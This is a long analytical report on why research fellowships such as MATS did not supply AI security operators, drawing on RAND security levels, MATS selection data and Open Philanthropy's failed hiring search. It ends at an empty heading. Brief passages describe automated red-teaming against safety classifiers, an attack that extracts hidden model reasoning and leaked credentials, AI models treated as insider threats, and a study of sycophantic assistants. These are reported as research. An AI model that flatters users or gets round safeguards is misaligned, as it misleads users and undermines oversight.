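# Why research fellowships did not supply AI security expertise

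## What AI security work requires, and what is being claimed

Companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ both alignment researchers and security engineers. An alignment researcher works on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. For example, she might give a model a task with a tempting shortcut, record how often it cheats, and look for activity inside the model that accompanies the cheating. A security engineer at the same company has to keep a foreign intelligence service from copying that model. He decides which machines may hold the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), who may log in to those machines, how much data may leave them, and which alarms need an immediate response at any hour. Successful alignment research produces findings that other people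 can check, whereas a security engineer who sees no breach may never learn whether the defences held or nobody tried them.

Security engineers protect the same model weights that some researchers need for their experiments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the study of a model's internal workings among the activities that need direct access to the weights, and would confine it to isolated enclaves where only tested and signed code may run. To a security engineer, a researcher with this access is also a possible route for an attacker to reach the weights.

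Model weights are worth stealing because they give a thief the result of training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running it costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

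AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, trained many of its researchers through research fellowships. These are funded programmes of roughly two to six months in which a fellow completes a project under a mentor. MATS, the largest, has run since 2021-22. People who defend computer systems mostly learned through years of paid work on live systems, government service and professional certificates. The claim that fellowships could not produce security expertise is based on this difference. Whether it is true depends on what AI security work involves and what "could not" means.

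### The kinds of work

AI security is information security applied to frontier AI. It protects model weights, training infrastructure, data, hardware and staff access from theft, alteration and disruption. It does not cover whether a model behaves well. RAND counted 38 ways to reach model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world.

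Infrastructure work means keeping software patched, separating networks, encrypting storage and knowing where every copy of the weights is. One forgotten, poorly guarded copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

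Identity and access work determines which people and programs can access what. When it fails, an outsider gets an employee's access, as happened in Operation Aurora, when attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from leading American companies, including Google. Some of RAND's experts insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Alignment researchers could be among those who lose access.

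Detection and response teams read logs, hunt for intruders and remove them. According to RAND, skilled attackers who settle into a network, known as advanced persistent threats, mostly stay for years before anyone finds them. Detecting them after they have stolen the weights is of limited use, since nobody can recall a copy. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters dispatch by Alper from the autumn of 2026, noted that few such thefts had come to light. This is limited reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

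Insiders already have access, so insider-risk staff vet colleagues, watch for unusual use of sensitive systems and plan for bribery, blackmail and job applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service. 盧 (2026), in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*, reports that two American senators asked nine AI companies that spring how they screened staff and who could access the model weights, and cited the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training technique, even if no file is taken. Insider risk has lately come to include the models themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical development work, which the company wants to search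 for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

All of this depends on hardware and physical security. An attacker who controls the chip or the cable can often bypass software protections, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Mistakes at this layer are slow to fix because new security features in AI chips take years to develop.

Red-teamers attack their own employer, or a client, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. If they do it badly, the company trusts a defence that does not work. Red-teaming also covers attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, which is a different skill. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission on all 24 combinations of question and classifier that it tried, but those classifiers guard against questions about biological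 weapons. The result does not show that the system, or a person with the same skill, could break into a data centre.

Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and speaks of getting many small things right. A security team that is excellent on networks but careless about contractors may still lose the model weights. Research is different because a fellow's project can deserve publication for doing one thing very well, even if it ignores everything around it.

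### Operators and researchers

Two kinds of people do this work, though job titles often don't distinguish them. A security operator designs, runs or defends live systems. A security researcher discovers and publishes new attacks, defences or designs. Suppose a researcher finds that a chip's power consumption leaks information about the model running on it. Her paper is finished once she has shown that the effect is real and that others can reproduce it. An operator who reads the paper has to find out whether his own data centre is exposed, fix the problem without halting a training run that costs millions, persuade the managers responsible for that run to accept the fix, and watch for attackers who have read the same paper.

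80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career guide from 2026, makes roughly this distinction by listing research separately from "engineering and defence". It advises that, in general, experienced security people can pick up the necessary AI knowledge much more easily than AI people can pick up security. That judgement comes from an in-depth review of the career, not from a trial. The guide still recommends fellowships, some to help experienced professionals move into the field and others to help newcomers get started.

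Security research and operational work overlap. RAND wants the strongest operating teams to be able to discover unknown software flaws, which most people would call research, and one co-author of the SL5 standard was a MATS fellow, according to the MATS listing for Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. But specifying a secure facility is a researcher's task, and someone else has to run it. A track that trains "AI security" fellows may be training researchers or operators, and one has to look at the fellows' daily work to tell which.

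### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, asked them how feasible each kind of attack was for each class, and assigned protective measures based on their answers. In its announcement of the report, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software at less than 20 per cent, and the most capable state's at more than 80 per cent.

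| Level | Attacker | What RAND asks of the security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Qualified staff available at all times |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Concrete experience with advanced persistent threats; varied experience from leading organisations |
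| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | More of that experience; ability to find unknown flaws; authority to put security first |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new item; everything from SL4 still applies |

RAND describes SL5 more tentatively than SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim a system at SL5 would thwart most of its attackers.

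The right-hand column matters most for the argument about fellowships. From SL3 upwards, RAND asks for experience because states have capabilities that nobody else has, so the team needs people who have dealt with states before. This is serious evidence, but RAND did not compare experienced teams with inexperienced ones to see which lost more secrets. Twenty of the 32 interviewees were security professionals in government, industry or AI companies, and people who learned on the job may overrate learning that way. RAND's experts also disagreed more at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

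By 2026 the scale had moved from a rough guide towards specific instructions. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from an American government catalogue, which a company could put in place within six to twelve months. The 2024 report had called SL5, the top level, "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a purpose-built SL5 facility is feasible with proven technology if it only runs finished models and its users accept limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access. Reaching SL5 while training a new model, or while letting researchers experiment on one, is much harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below SL5 and expects that, on the default path, companies will automate AI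 research before they reach it.

The companies do not publish their security levels, so any estimate is partly guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* is harsher about Anthropic and takes the company's run of blunders over three months as evidence of a low baseline. Anthropic's security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. This is close to SL3, and the company expected to need a higher standard against theft by states. In its roadmap, Anthropic still hopes for high protection against "most attackers" and declines to guarantee a specific level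 of effectiveness against future ones.

The next step is therefore roughly from SL3 to SL4. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendation. Part of that step requires engineering and money. Anthropic has built prototype environments to find out how much extreme isolation would reduce productivity, though without matching physical security. The rest requires people who have faced intelligence services before.

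### Three readings of the claim

"Fellowships could not produce security expertise" can mean that the programmes did not try, that they tried and failed, or that they could not have succeeded in principle. People easily confuse these meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

One could test the claim that the programmes did not try to supply AI security expertise by checking their records for which tracks they offered and when, who the mentors were, what they asked of applicants, and what they told their funders. The claim would be wrong if an early fellowship had set out to train people for operational posts. A track with "security" in its title would not be enough to disprove it, because if the fellows in that track wrote papers on tricking chatbots, the organisers were trying to produce researchers.

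Showing that fellowships tried and failed to supply security expertise takes more evidence: a programme that aimed to supply it, enough time for graduates to find work, and a record of the work they found. Placement figures alone would mislead, because a programme that admits engineers with ten years of defensive experience and sends them to AI companies has redirected expertise without producing any. A better test compares graduates with similar applicants who did not get a place. A programme also has to be judged against what it attempted, so a one-week introductory course has not failed if its students cannot run a security team.

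The claim of impossibility is the strongest of the three, and disappointing results alone cannot establish it, since the programmes might just have been badly designed. It needs an argument about how people learn this work. RAND's findings suggest two. The first is that if most serious state attacks never become public, a mentor without access to classified material cannot teach them and a fellow cannot read about them. The second is that a company reducing the number of people with access to its weights has good reason to keep out a visitor who will leave in three months. On the other hand, fellows might learn much of what live systems teach by using a realistic practice range, or they might spend the whole term inside an operations team working on less important systems. Even a handful of novices who became dependable operators this way would refute the absolute claim, though it might well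 still be true that this happens rarely, and not in a few months.

The 80,000 Hours career guide says that a security mindset "takes time and practice to develop", and that the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend that time. This does not show that training is impossible, since a longer programme could still work. The readings can also both be true. Organisers may have avoided operational training because they believed it could not work, in which case it matters whether anyone had checked.

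The claim that research fellowships did not supply AI security expertise has to be assessed separately for operators and researchers. A fellow publishing a new attack on AI chips is evidence against the claim about researchers, but it does not show whether the same programme could train anyone to defend the building where the chips are.

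## MATS: how a fellowship produces alignment researchers

A MATS fellow works full time on a research project for about three months. According to MATS, 631 researchers have taken part and produced more than 220 publications. MATS, which stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars in 2024, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It has a systems security track, but most places still go to people who run experiments on models.

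A track is a broad area of research containing several streams. Each stream is a mentor, or a group of mentors, with an agenda that fellows join. Mentors also compete for places. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to MATS as mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80 fellows. It wanted to choose among the mentors by asking experts which research directions were good. Choosing mentors this way limits what fellows can learn. Someone who has spent fifteen years protecting a bank from intruders may be an excellent teacher, but without a research agenda they have little to put in a mentor application.

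### Getting a place

MATS (2026) told candidates that most people needed one or two hours to apply for the summer 2026 cohort. A large language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria. Applicants with good enough grades could apply to individual streams, and the mentors of each stream ranked the applicants they wanted.

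MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. Of these, 1,991 passed the first screen, 804 reached the mentors' stage, 189 got onto at least one ranked list and 126, or 5.7 per cent of applicants, received offers. The acceptance rate was 33 per cent in summer 2022, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

| Track | Applied | Reached the mentors' stage | Ranked | Offered a place |
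|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| Whole cohort | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap. MATS also gives a figure of about 600 for the last stage, which matches the empirical track, not the whole cohort. Compute Infrastructure, probably the closest of the five tracks to security work, had the lowest success rate, at about 2 per cent compared with 6 per cent for the empirical track.

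These numbers come from 31 short, unsigned analyses on a website separate from MATS's own. The overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and gives their purpose as designing the autumn selection. The analyses use five cohorts of application records and mentors' ratings of individual fellows, so the work was almost certainly done by MATS staff or someone working for them. A methods note in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mentions CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. This suggests that an AI system did part of the analysis and perhaps some of the writing. In several places the text contradicts the tables beside it. The tables are generally more reliable, but they also have problems.

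### Scoring two applicants

The empirical track covers hands-on machine-learning experiments. Each applicant to it received a composite score between 0 and 4:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance factor is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams she applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

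Suppose two people apply to streams that study the inner workings of models. One has defended company networks for ten years and has written many internal reports but no papers. The other is a master's student in machine learning who has published a short paper on the streams' subject. The scores in this table are invented, except for MATS's relevance factors.

| | Security engineer | Machine-learning student |
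|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1 | 3 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 3 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Technical execution, by the formula | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Composite, by the formula | 1.79 | 2.90 |

The engineer scores 0.60 for research, 0.735 for technical execution and 0.45 for soft skills, a total of 1.785. The student scores 1.50, 0.945 and 0.45, a total of 2.895. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, first-time applicants averaged 1.51 across the whole pool and 2.44 among those in the empirical track who reached the mentors. The engineer would be a better candidate than most applicants but would probably still not get through.

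Research accounts for 0.90 of the 1.11-point gap between them. Software engineering can add at most 0.42, and the formula has no term for experience dealing with intruders. The engineer could apply to a defensive security stream, where his career might count as directly relevant, which would raise his score to about 2.2. To pass the average of 2.44, he would also need a better research record. One as good as the student's would bring him to about 2.7. MATS advises candidates to show their skills through publications, blog posts and open-source projects, but this is difficult for an engineer whose best work is confidential to his employer.

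The formula applied to the empirical track, and other tracks were scored differently. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that the Policy & Strategy and Technical Governance tracks scored analytical communication instead of technical execution and gave research skills two relevance factors, one for policy and one for technical work. Research also mattered a great deal in these tracks, where none of the 91 applicants with low research scores made a ranked list.

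MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* later calculated which weights would have best predicted the mentors' choices, using data on 480 applicants, 65 of whom mentors had ranked. The weight on research rose to 0.57, mathematics went from 0.07 to 0.23, software engineering went from about 0.11 to 0.15, and machine-learning engineering fell to zero. The fitted weights would hardly have helped the engineer in the example, who would score 1.89 against the student's 2.85. They were also only slightly better at predicting the mentors' choices. A randomly chosen ranked applicant outscores a randomly chosen unranked one about 67 per cent of the time under MATS's own weights, and about 71 per cent under the fitted weights.

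Some people got in by other routes. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS advanced 14 applicants because of their coding tests, and that mentors ranked five of them. It also found that mentors working on AI control and oversight, which means monitoring and restricting models that may misbehave, favoured software engineering and soft skills, while those studying the insides of models favoured mathematics and research.

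Applications predict later performance poorly, so small differences in score mean little. In three earlier cohorts, each with complete records on 55 to 67 fellows, the information in applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to the table in MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25 per cent. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but MATS found almost no relation between them and mentors' later ratings.

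*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful candidate's account of applying for autumn 2026, suggests what mentors look for. The candidate had no machine-learning experience on paper but had written three papers in mathematics and automated planning. The candidate did badly on a coding test, took a test of research judgement and wrote about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams. The application failed at eight of them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, offered a 25-minute interview, which the candidate spent mostly on presenting a paper received the day before. The candidate believed that a detailed research proposal had led to the interview. This is only one case, but most of the stages tested research ability and none tested anything a security operator does.

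### The project and the reference

The summer 2026 programme ran for up to 12 weeks, and MATS says the autumn one runs for ten. Fellows get housing, meals, a stipend of about $1,250 a week and around $2,000 a week for computing power. They spend most of their time on one project.

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes how a large shared stream matches people to projects. In the first week, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects they would like to supervise. Fellows have about a week to try some out and say which they prefer. From the second week, each project has a main mentor, usually the person who pitched it, who decides on the important milestones. In other streams, the mentor sets the direction or agrees on a topic with the fellow.

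Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages between meetings. One AI control mentor spends the weekly hour going through the fellow's research log and likes a short update every day. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager employed by MATS, who helps when a project stalls. About halfway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results to an audience from the field.

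MATS estimates that three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. Extensions account for about 60 per cent of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Fellows who took a four-month extension in 2024 told MATS that in the first ten weeks they had only started to build momentum and were far from having publishable results.

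MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that 62 per cent of the 42 people who left after the sixth main programme had at least one publication, compared with 94 per cent of the 33 who stayed for the extension. In the next cohort the figures were 70 and 80 per cent. Mentors endorse their stronger fellows, so the extra months cannot explain the whole gap, but judging MATS by its twelve-week main programme alone would miss much of how it works.

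A fellow also leaves with a mentor who can vouch for her, which may help her more than the paper does. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they trusted having worked with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. The reason was that organisations were short of senior people and could not spare anyone to supervise a weak recruit. Ordinary academic references were little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A known AI safety researcher who has supervised ten fellows can say which was best. Some interviewees still thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

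### Where the alumni went

MATS has published several sets of outcome figures, but none is very solid. Mentors surveyed by MATS for the winter 2023-24 cohort thought that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team.

The follow-up results for the extension after that programme were less encouraging about jobs. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants about five months after they finished. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, many of them as independent researchers or doctoral students, and three had no job. MATS found no clear case of a participant who had planned to join a frontier AI company's safety work and then did, though one took a technical job outside safety at such a company. In a separate survey of 16 participants, most worried about whether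 they were technically ready. One concern was that top companies asked for three to five years of experience in software or machine-learning engineering.

MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, of which 106 appear in its main table. Replying was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do it. According to the text, between half and 80 per cent or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations. The table's percentages for the separate cohorts add up to about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. They also put about 86 of the 106 at frontier AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. An Anthropic employee might reasonably tick both boxes, but after the 2024 results it is hard to believe that four in five respondents worked at frontier companies. The answers were most likely miscoded,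 so neither percentage deserves much weight.

The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. According to the text, they mentioned new skills less often than connections and a stronger CV, but in the table skills came first: 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If the table is right, fellows thought they had learned something as well as gained a credential, although this is only their own opinion of a programme they had chosen to join.

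The claim that people repeat most often has even less evidence behind it. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80 per cent of its 446 alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", but it gave no sample size. Its website now gives 75 per cent. The drop could be due to recent fellows who are still looking for work, or to a different way of counting. The figure has a bigger flaw as a measure of security expertise, because it combines safety and security, so a graduate who protects model weights counts the same as one who studies why models flatter their users.

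None of these figures compares fellows with similar people who did not get in. MATS could make that comparison using the 63 applicants it put on the waiting list in 2026, all of whom at least one stream had wanted. If many of them still end up in AI safety, then the fellowship is mostly selecting people who would have become researchers without it.

### Why a few months with a mentor can be enough

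MATS aims to complete the training of people who are already close to being alignment researchers. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, yams, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, while the main programme then lasted ten weeks. They consider it more reliable to pick people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Research is well suited to this kind of final training.

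*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS lists among its fellows' work, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. It also examined the human ratings that companies use to train such assistants and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Work like this consists of many small experiments. If one gives a strange result, the researcher can often find out why and rerun it within days, and a mistake wastes some computing time. A mentor who has made the same mistakes can look at the results for an hour and say that the comparison is unfair or the effect is too small to pursue. Once the paper is published, outsiders can check it and employers can read it.

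The fellowship does not work equally well for every researcher. yams, Jones and colleagues divide researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and let the results guide them. Connectors develop new ideas about what the field should study. Amplifiers know enough to follow technical research but are most valuable as managers and communicators. Safety teams at the biggest AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, and MATS decided to favour Iterators because they were comparatively easy to find, train and place. Connectors need long arguments with busy experts and may have nothing to show after a summer. According to the study, Amplifiers learn mainly from ordinary work experience.

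Mentors rate fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but in MATS's analysis a single overall impression explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Mentors can probably tell good fellows from weak ones but not identify exactly what the weak ones lack.

Some security research has the same advantages as alignment research. MATS also features *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), which describes an attack on the encrypted records that AI companies send to customers' computers in place of a model's private reasoning. Panfilov, Schaeffer and colleagues passed a record from one model to a weaker model from the same company that could be prompted to print the reasoning in plain text. They then tried the method on 315,320 records that developers had left in public places and recovered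 182 passwords or other credentials. The researchers did not need a job at any of the companies, and they could tell straight away whether the attack had worked. This is good evidence that fellows can do security research. Fixing the flaw for millions of customers without breaking their software is a different job, which falls to the companies' own engineers.

### Jobs that need years in industry

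The 2025 interviews showed a similar division inside alignment work. MATS reports that at frontier AI companies, some people test new safety ideas and others build the successful ones into products. For example, the second group has to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following ordinary instructions. Nobody can study this work outside the companies, and it requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The companies mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems, so fellowship graduates start at a disadvantage.

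This finding is about how models behave and has no direct bearing on protecting their weights. MATS based it on impressions from 23 interviews, and managers who spent years in industry may overrate that experience. But a security operator's job also depends on private systems, and mistakes in it also affect other people's work. Product engineering is at least close to what alignment researchers study, so if fellowships struggle to prepare people for it, they will probably find security operations harder.

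Up to 2025, when MATS asked what kinds of people the field was short of, it mostly asked people who hired researchers. The 2024 study sorted employers into AI companies' safety teams, small and growing research organisations, and universities, and the 2025 study added more on government and policy. Neither treated security teams as a type of employer with needs of its own.

The 2025 study suggested narrowing the gap in engineering experience by having fellows share a computing cluster and a large codebase, submit changes for review, and learn to work on systems they had not built. This practice could be valuable, because the 2024 study had warned that many developers would be overwhelmed by a large AI company's code. But it would not include a security operator's main difficulty, which is that someone is trying to break in.

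## Open Philanthropy's search for a security expert, 2018 to 2019

The American funder Open Philanthropy began a preliminary search for a security expert to hire in February 2018, more than three years before MATS took its first fellows. It funded work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), mainly those from advanced AI and engineered pandemics, and some of this work involved information that a hostile government might want. By June 2019 it had found nobody, and two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, explained why in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They were not writing officially for Open Philanthropy.

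The expert was to work full time, mostly for Open Philanthropy's grantees. The job was to judge which security measures were feasible and how far they would deter an attacker, help grantees introduce them, and build a field of security experts who cared about catastrophic risk.

### Why the post stayed empty

Senior security professionals, including candidates for the job, repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a seller's market. Talented people could choose among jobs managing large teams and protecting very large systems, with six- to seven-figure pay. Working for a philanthropic funder would do less for their reputation in the field. The job also didn't match a familiar role, such as security analyst or chief information security officer (the executive responsible for a company's security), which made it less attractive to people who were cautious about their careers.

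Open Philanthropy's staff knew too little about the security profession to attract good applicants easily or to evaluate them. They also hesitated to give a newcomer sensitive information and knowledge of their systems' weaknesses. A bad choice could do more harm than at an ordinary employer, because grantees might feel obliged to work with their funder's expert despite misgivings.

Open Philanthropy effectively needed a security expert it already trusted to help it choose one. MATS mentors fill that role for alignment research, but in 2018 Open Philanthropy had nobody who could fill it for security. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people who shared their concerns would go into security and later advise them.

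Only the seller's market points directly to a shortage of skilled people. The other reasons explain why skilled people preferred other jobs, or why Open Philanthropy might have failed to recognise them. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not publish the salary or the number of candidates, so a better-paid and more conventional post might have been filled. A recent graduate of a short programme would have been a poor substitute in any case, because a funder's only security expert has no senior colleague to learn from.

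One reader of the post, who had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring, doubted that the search was so difficult. The reader thought that someone who could protect an unusual arrangement of cloud servers was probably available, perhaps for more than $200 an hour, and wondered whether Open Philanthropy really wanted people who could invent new cryptography.

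Open Philanthropy replied that it mostly wanted a "security officer" who would work out how an attacker, possibly a state, might target a particular organisation. The officer would then develop partly custom defences, find out how much inconvenience the staff would tolerate, and train them. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they had not met its needs. In answer to another question, it added that most security staff protect one organisation, whereas this expert would serve several with quite different needs. It had also struggled to find experienced people who readily adapted their usual thinking to unusual threats.

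This exchange limits what the failed search can show. People with ordinary security skills were available for hire by the hour in 2019, but Open Philanthropy could not find an experienced generalist who had good judgement about unfamiliar threats and wanted to work in its area of philanthropy.

### Training in other people's organisations

Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people who already worried about catastrophic risk consider learning security and then bringing that knowledge back to the field. Their best guess was that these people should train in a top industry team, for example at Google or another major technology company. They also suggested, less confidently, government work at agencies such as America's National Security Agency or its British counterpart, GCHQ. Some large security companies and government bodies offered graduate training to people with a technical background.

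They expected such people to find the work more attractive than other security experts would, and perhaps to do parts of it better. Someone who had thought for years about advanced AI might focus more on defending against states, or on the security problems specific to the most powerful systems. If no suitable job appeared, a trained security engineer could still earn a good living elsewhere.

Zabel and Muehlhauser warned that they had not investigated the career in much detail and that the people they had consulted disagreed about the best way to enter it. They expected the training to be very challenging and did not know how many of those who tried it would succeed. They recommended the switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within the next couple of years.

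Zabel and Muehlhauser neither proposed a fellowship nor argued against one. For Open Philanthropy in this period, the claim that fellowships did not supply security expertise most naturally means that nobody tried one. This was understandable, because Google was already paying people to learn security, so a funder could get trained people without building a programme. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought the field needed only about 3 to 15 such experts in 2019, and a cohort the size of MATS's would have produced several times as many graduates as there were jobs.

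A commenter who had run security at a start-up called Reserve listed what a beginner should look for in a first job: good technical mentors, experience responding to real threats, practice attacking systems, and practice persuading colleagues outside security to adopt protective measures. A research fellowship could offer mentors and probably practice attacking systems, but not the other two. The commenter also doubted that a junior government job would teach as much as one at a leading technology company. Muehlhauser or Zabel largely agreed, but pointed out that an employee with a strong security clearance might learn classified ways to repel state attackers.

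A commenter called Taymon told Zabel and Muehlhauser that the post had led him to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer, which he was about to start. The rotation was no longer than some research fellowships, but it was for existing Google employees and put him in a security engineering job instead of on a research project. Another reader later asked how the move had gone and where he had ended up, but got no answer, so Taymon's case shows only that this route into security was available.

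Other readers wanted to know whether money was the obstacle. One set up a survey about barriers to entering security careers, focused on whether funding would help. They arranged for staff at Open Philanthropy and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to see the results. This was probably the closest anyone in the discussion came to considering a funded training route.

### The same advice in 2022 and 2023

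By 2022, attention had moved from a funder and its grantees to the AI companies. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and Ben Mann had been Anthropic's entire security team in 2022, both part-time. Also in 2022, he and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, published a follow-up to the 2019 post about problems that information security might help solve, including how to protect AI companies from states. Ladish was also looking for more people to work on such problems, and he was nervous because the defences were so far from adequate.

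In the 80,000 Hours career review of January 2023, Jarrah Bloomfield expanded on the 2019 advice. Bloomfield told beginners to spend their first few years where they would learn fastest, preferably in a mature organisation that already managed its security well. There they could see good practice, ask experienced colleagues what was feasible, and find out why even good organisations fell short. Many organisations working on catastrophic risk were too small to train a beginner properly, so Bloomfield advised moving to one after learning the trade elsewhere.

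Bloomfield did not require a degree or a professional certificate. Someone comfortable with computers could start on an IT help desk, because much of what a security operator needs is a working knowledge of how organisations run their systems. He preferred defensive jobs to jobs testing clients' defences, since a tester sees fewer parts of an organisation's security and may never have to implement a fix.

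80,000 Hours then promoted information security to its list of priority careers. One reason, according to *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, was that people in key organisations, particularly AI companies, often called these roles very important but hard to fill. The article did not name them or say how many roles were vacant. Many of these organisations also wanted staff who cared about preventing catastrophe, a requirement that had also been part of Open Philanthropy's difficulty.

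The agreement between the 2019 post and the 2023 review is weaker evidence than it looks. Ladish commented on the post before publication and contributed to the review. Neither compared people who had trained in industry with people who had trained in other ways. Both record the advice of a small group, some of whom had learned security on the job.

The most useful evidence from this period is about how long retraining takes. In spring 2023 Jason Clinton, who led the security team for Google Chrome's infrastructure, used *EA Infosec* to advertise a book club for people in effective altruism who wanted to learn security. He had built his team partly from experienced security staff and partly from strong software engineers with no security background. The engineers went through an 18-month training programme, which Clinton considered successful. The first five months covered theory, and they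 also practised and shadowed security reviews.

His book club offered a version of those five months. Members would read two chapters of a secure-engineering manual every fortnight and discuss them for an hour, with about 11 meetings over 22 weeks. With one to two hours of reading per meeting, the course would take 22 to 33 hours including discussion, but excluding any practice members did on their own. Clinton called it a significant first step but not enough to change careers. He thought people with about three years of engineering experience could keep up, and told a recent graduate that all of it would be out of reach.

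Clinton was describing his own programme, and he gave no pass rate or definition of success. Still, Google turned people without a security background into security staff through deliberate training, so the skill does not require a whole career in security. But the trainees were already strong engineers, and they needed 18 months in a working team that defended against state attackers and insiders. A three-month fellowship is shorter than the theory part of Google's training.

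### Testing the forecast

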